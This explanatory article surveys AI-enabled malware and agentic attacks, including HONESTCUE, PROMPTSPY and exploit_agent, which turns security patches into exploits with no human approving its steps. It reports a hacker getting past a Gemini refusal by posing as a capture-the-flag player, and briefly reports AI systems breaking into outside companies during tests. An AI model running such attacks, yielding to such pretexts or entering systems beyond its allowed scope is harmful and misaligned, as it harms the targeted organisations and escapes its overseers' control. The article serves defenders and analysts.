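David Sancho, a senior threat researcher at Trend Micro, argued that malware that relies on an outside model can fail whenever the connection does, and that on a network where nobody uses Gemini, a request to Gemini is itself a warning sign. Google had also disabled the keys, so new infections no longer worked. His argument is strong for PROMPTFLUX, but he was wrong to say that all the samples call Gemini. PROMPTSTEAL calls Qwen, and Google can't shut off that access. Attackers could also run an open model on their own server. Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, told Axios that this concerned him because attackers who download a model might be able to weaken its safeguards.

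Hutchins returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with his employer, the security company Expel (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*). He said that self-rewriting malware is decades old and that criminals can already buy good tools for making it. Security companies responded long ago by watching what a program does, such as which files it opens, because its appearance is so easy to change. Even if PROMPTFLUX had worked, it would have had to get past this kind of detection. The objection applies less to malware that uses a model to choose its actions, since those choices can change what the program does as well as how it looks.

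Google's researchers were more cautious than the headline. The November report described the malware as "still nascent", and Leonard told Axios that this wasn't "the sky is falling". John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, agreed that most of it was experimental but told O'Flaherty that it was "a step forward from hypothetical" and would soon be practical. The critics and GTIG largely agreed about the state of the samples in 2025 but disagreed about how much these early, clumsy versions indicated about later malware.

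The same report found that most misuse of Gemini was still aimed at productivity. One hacker linked to China asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but gave useful help after the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, mistakenly exposed its control server's address and an encryption key in a script it asked Gemini to help with, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

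### HONESTCUE

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described another family, HONESTCUE, which it had first seen the previous September. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, which was supposed to use Gemini to rewrite itself, HONESTCUE uses Gemini to write a missing part, a small program that downloads and runs the next piece of malware. HONESTCUE receives this program as source code, compiles it and runs it directly in memory, so this stage leaves no malicious program on the disk for a scanner to examine.

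The request looks harmless because many legitimate programs download and run files, for example to install updates. GTIG thought a model was unlikely to recognise the request as malicious without knowing the code's purpose. PROMPTLOCK's developers had relied on the same weakness. A provider that judges each request separately will struggle to stop such requests, but it can close the account once it has found the malware.

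HONESTCUE sent the model a fixed request, as PROMPTSTEAL did, and gave it no feedback. A single VirusTotal user had submitted the samples, which differed only slightly. GTIG concluded that one person or a small group with modest skills was probably still testing the idea. GTIG had not yet seen state-backed groups or information operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

### PROMPTSPY

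The same month, ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor (malware that gives attackers continuing access to a device). It poses as a banking app and lets its operators see the screen and control the phone remotely. It uses Gemini to lock itself in the list of recent apps so that neither the user nor the phone can easily close it. The screen viewing and remote control don't use generative AI.

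The steps for locking an app vary between phones, so a script of fixed taps would often fail. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a text description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button. Gemini replies with an action, such as a long press at a certain point. The malware performs the action through Android's accessibility service, which can read the screen and tap on the user's behalf, then sends Gemini a description of the new screen. This repeats until Gemini confirms that the app is locked. The malware also keeps the earlier exchanges, which lets the model handle tasks with several steps.

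This malware is more autonomous than PROMPTSTEAL because the model receives the result of each action and can adjust the next one. But its task is narrow, and the victim must first install the malware and grant it access to the accessibility service.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) argued in May 2026 that PROMPTSPY's developers had broader plans. The malware stores its goal separately from its main instructions, so the developers could reuse the same loop for other tasks on the phone. ESET had described the model and prompt as fixed in the code. The two accounts are compatible if the developers built a general tool and gave it one task, but GTIG's published evidence shows only a flexible design, not that Gemini carried out a second task.

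GTIG also found that the operators could replace the Gemini key and the control servers remotely, without reinstalling the malware. This partly answers Sancho's point about disabled keys, because closing one account would not necessarily stop existing infections. Google would also have to find and close each replacement.

Nobody has shown that PROMPTSPY spread widely. ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. However, a website that apparently distributed it and a fake bank page in Spanish pointed to intended victims in Argentina. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

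Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed another variation, CLOSEDQUORUM, in September 2026. Language models vote on which of the malware's built-in actions to take next, according to Gridinsoft's *PROMPTFLUX*. Talos did not confirm that CLOSEDQUORUM had been used in real attacks, and the public version contained dummy credentials.

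## exploit_agent: exploitation with no human in the loop

PROMPTSPY used a language model for one small task on a phone. In *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published on September 8, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described AI agents that ran much larger parts of real attacks. Two months later, GTIG reported exploit_agent, a system that turns a security patch into an attempted break-in with no human in the loop, so nobody directs or approves its steps while it runs.

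### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The main case in the September report came from a breach that Mandiant investigated. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a system of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions. The instructions included prewritten text files, called playbooks, for scanning other organisations' systems and collecting credentials such as passwords and access keys.

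The agents ran the scans and fixed errors as they came up. They used the first victim's internet addresses, so the traffic looked legitimate, and kept switching between them, which makes traffic harder to block. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the whole campaign in under six hours and collected thousands of credentials.

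CyberInsider reports that GTIG's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the campaign and considered its speed and independence the important part. The attacker still chose the goal, got into the cloud account and supplied the playbooks.

GTIG also found an exposed server running "Recon", a platform on which agents did reconnaissance. Recon later became a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. A Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to try to design an agent for the early steps of an intrusion, but did not succeed in building it. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

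GTIG qualified these findings, but two outlets reported the qualification differently. SiliconANGLE wrote that GTIG had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported the narrower claim that GTIG had not seen attackers use a pipeline that finds and exploits *zero-days* from end to end. Because exploit_agent attacks n-days, flaws that already have a fix, the November report overturned September's finding if SiliconANGLE's wording is right, but not if CyberInsider's is.

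### How exploit_agent works

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* on November 16, 2026. Its analysts had found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. As Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describe it, the system links several AI agents and works through four steps:

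1. It continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch.
2. It infers from the changes which flaw the patch was meant to fix.
3. It drafts an exploit for the old version.
4. It runs the exploit.

The agents use both frontier models, the most advanced available, and models that run on the operator's own machines, so closing the operator's accounts would not necessarily stop the system. GTIG suspects that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked group in the September report, similarly ran open models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

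### What a patch gives away

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals roughly where the flaw was. For example, if an update adds a check that a visitor has permission to open a file, the previous version probably lacked that check. Attackers have long compared versions by hand, which takes time and skill.

This comparison suits a language model because there is little to read. Someone studying a patch knows that there was a flaw and can start from the changed lines, while someone looking for a zero-day has to consider a whole program and may find nothing. Riley reports that GTIG made a similar argument, that attackers may find it more efficient to point models at n-days than to hunt for zero-days because the material for a patched flaw is finite. Big Sleep's developers had similarly narrowed the search by giving their agent recent changes to SQLite, although they wanted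 flaws that nobody had fixed.

An n-day becomes less useful to attackers as people update. Suppose 10,000 websites run a vulnerable application, and each day a tenth of those still vulnerable install the patch. An attacker who has an exploit after one day can reach 9,000 sites, while one who needs two weeks can reach only about 2,300. Automation is therefore most useful in the first few days. It also does part of weaponization, the most common bottleneck in DeepMind's analysis.

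Attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers, show how quickly flaws can now be exploited. In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in the program and exploited them as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign in which attackers had probably used language models to build their exploits. The campaign went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one case, the attackers went from their first foothold to domain administrator, an account that controls an organisation's Windows network, within minutes.

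### What else was on the server

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. Information about the victims suggested that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

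Comments in a configuration file were in Russian. One, quoted by Markovic (2026) in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, labels the language model keys as for the "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the system as a trial. The file also has a note to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so a model may have written the file. Even then, the comments would still point to a Russian speaker, since a model usually replies in its user's language.

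The Russian-language comments are weak evidence of who that person was or whom they worked for, because people in many countries speak Russian and an attacker can plant comments to mislead investigators. GTIG didn't name a group or a government.

The stolen data is good evidence that the operator had broken into real organisations, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent had done it, since the operator could have got in another way, for example with the password-guessing scripts. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG and one of the report's authors, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attacker had used language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". This suggests that some attempts worked, though the phrase could also describe the attacker's aim. Google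 did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, 2026).

### Was it a first?

Google said that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto quotes this sentence, but his article opens with the much broader claim that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack run by AI from end to end, with no human in the loop.

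The evidence supports Google's sentence better than Otto's opening:

| Part of the attack | Evidence of automation |
|---|---|
| Building the system and supplying the model keys | Probably a person's work, perhaps with an AI assistant; the note about the keys is addressed to a user |
| Choosing which applications and websites to attack | Unclear; the interest in French websites may reflect a person's choice |
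| Comparing code, finding the flaw and writing the exploit | Automated |
| Running the exploit | Automated, with no approval needed |
| Exploring the network, guessing passwords and installing webshells | Scripts existed, but it is unclear whether agents or a person started them |
| Using the stolen data | Unknown |

Attackers used scripts to automate their work long before language models. But if a person read the results of each script before starting the next, a human was in the loop for much of the intrusion. Otto and Matthews don't report which applications exploit_agent attacked, how long it needed after a patch, or how often its exploits worked. Without a success rate, it's hard to tell whether the system is dangerous or mostly fails.

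Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more carefully than Otto did. He told Information Age it was designed to turn a newly released patch into "an attempted break-in" with nobody directing it at each stage.

Vanderlee also qualified the word "first", calling exploit_agent "the first example that we identified". GTIG found it on a server the operator had left exposed. A more careful operator could have run something similar months earlier without Google noticing.

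Google's publicity was less cautious than its report. An accompanying statement announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Google's post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product as protection against such attacks. Google's commercial interest in making the threat sound new doesn't make the technical finding false, but it is a good reason to rely on the report's narrower wording.

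Other companies had already announced related firsts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, detected that September, in which attackers used its model Claude both for advice and to carry out attacks. People chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions, so the case doesn't conflict with Google's claim about a process with no human in the loop.

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, published by the security software company Tenable, calls JADEPUFFER "the first documented agentic threat actor". JADEPUFFER got in through a platform for building AI workflows and then carried out database extortion. Tenable groups it with six other incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, in which the AI systems were "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Whether JADEPUFFER was an earlier case of unattended exploitation than exploit_agent depends on how much its operators did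 themselves, and on whether the definition requires an AI system to discover the flaw or only to exploit it. Google's claim requires both.

AI systems had also entered real companies' systems with no attacker behind them. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Gemini had done so during tests, and Google confirmed that its model had entered outside systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that July. These incidents don't contradict GTIG's claim, which is about "threat actors", meaning hostile people and groups. But they mean that a break-in without a person directing it was no longer new by November. exploit_agent differed from these cases because someone had built it for that purpose.

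### Borrowed testing tools

Attackers don't have to build such a system themselves. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and programmers have published free frameworks in which AI agents do part of this work. Criminals and suspected Chinese-linked spies have started using the same frameworks for real attacks on organisations.

GTIG saw one attacker use CAIRN, a multi-agent framework of this kind, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised platform built on PentAGI from late August to early October 2026 and scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Scanning is an early step, and Riley doesn't mention any break-ins in the PentAGI case. GTIG also found evidence that a Chinese-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

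ARTEX, another of these frameworks, has attracted the most attention. On October 30, Google's Mandiant and GTIG published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which includes advice on defending against it. Two weeks later the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

The frameworks can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. They also change tactics according to how the target responds, unlike PROMPTSTEAL, which made the same requests on every computer. According to Riley, though, attackers use the frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion, so these cases are closer to the September credential theft than to exploit_agent. They also show that attackers now need to build very little themselves. GTIG thought it "highly likely" that attackers would keep using such frameworks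 around the world, because they are easy to start using, extend with new exploits and run on a large scale.

Some criminals avoid the cost of running AI models by stealing access to paid AI services or running models on a victim's cloud account. Google said that some victims had faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that the worst cases had reached $1 million in total.

### The zero-day count

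GTIG counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. GTIG also found that disclosures of vulnerabilities and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August, according to Markovic.

In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. It warned that the numbers could change as researchers discovered past incidents. One or two busy groups could also have raised August's total, since it covers only a single month.

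Neither Otto nor Markovic reports that GTIG attributed the increase to AI. The count couldn't establish this, because it includes flaws that attackers used regardless of how they found them. AI may have contributed to the increase, as GTIG believes it did to the criminal exploit it described in May, but better detection may have too. When exploit_agent works as GTIG describes, it starts from a published patch, so it would not add to the count.

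### Noisy attacks and broken exploits

GTIG said the current frameworks for letting agents run freely "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces of code that make attackers easier to catch. This helps organisations that monitor their networks and can react in time. It is less help to a small website with no security staff, or when an attacker can take control of a network within minutes. GTIG expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

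Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two vulnerabilities on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. They were a nuisance to defenders, who had to work out which ones were real.

This is a useful warning against counting exploits as attacks, but it is weak evidence about exploit_agent, because exploit_agent runs what it writes, while a person who publishes an exploit may never have tested it. A system like this can keep trying after many failures if each attempt takes few resources, although every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. The PaperCut case also shows that skilled people can quickly get a working exploit from a model.

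John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods and were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. He was describing what DeepMind in 2025 proposed calling throughput uplift. Costello described capability uplift as well. He thought AI would let smaller criminal groups do work that might previously have required a specialist, while well-funded state hackers would keep their edge in long, sophisticated operations. exploit_agent could provide both kinds of uplift, but without knowing how skilled its operator was, nobody outside the investigation can say whether it gave them a new ability or only saved them time.
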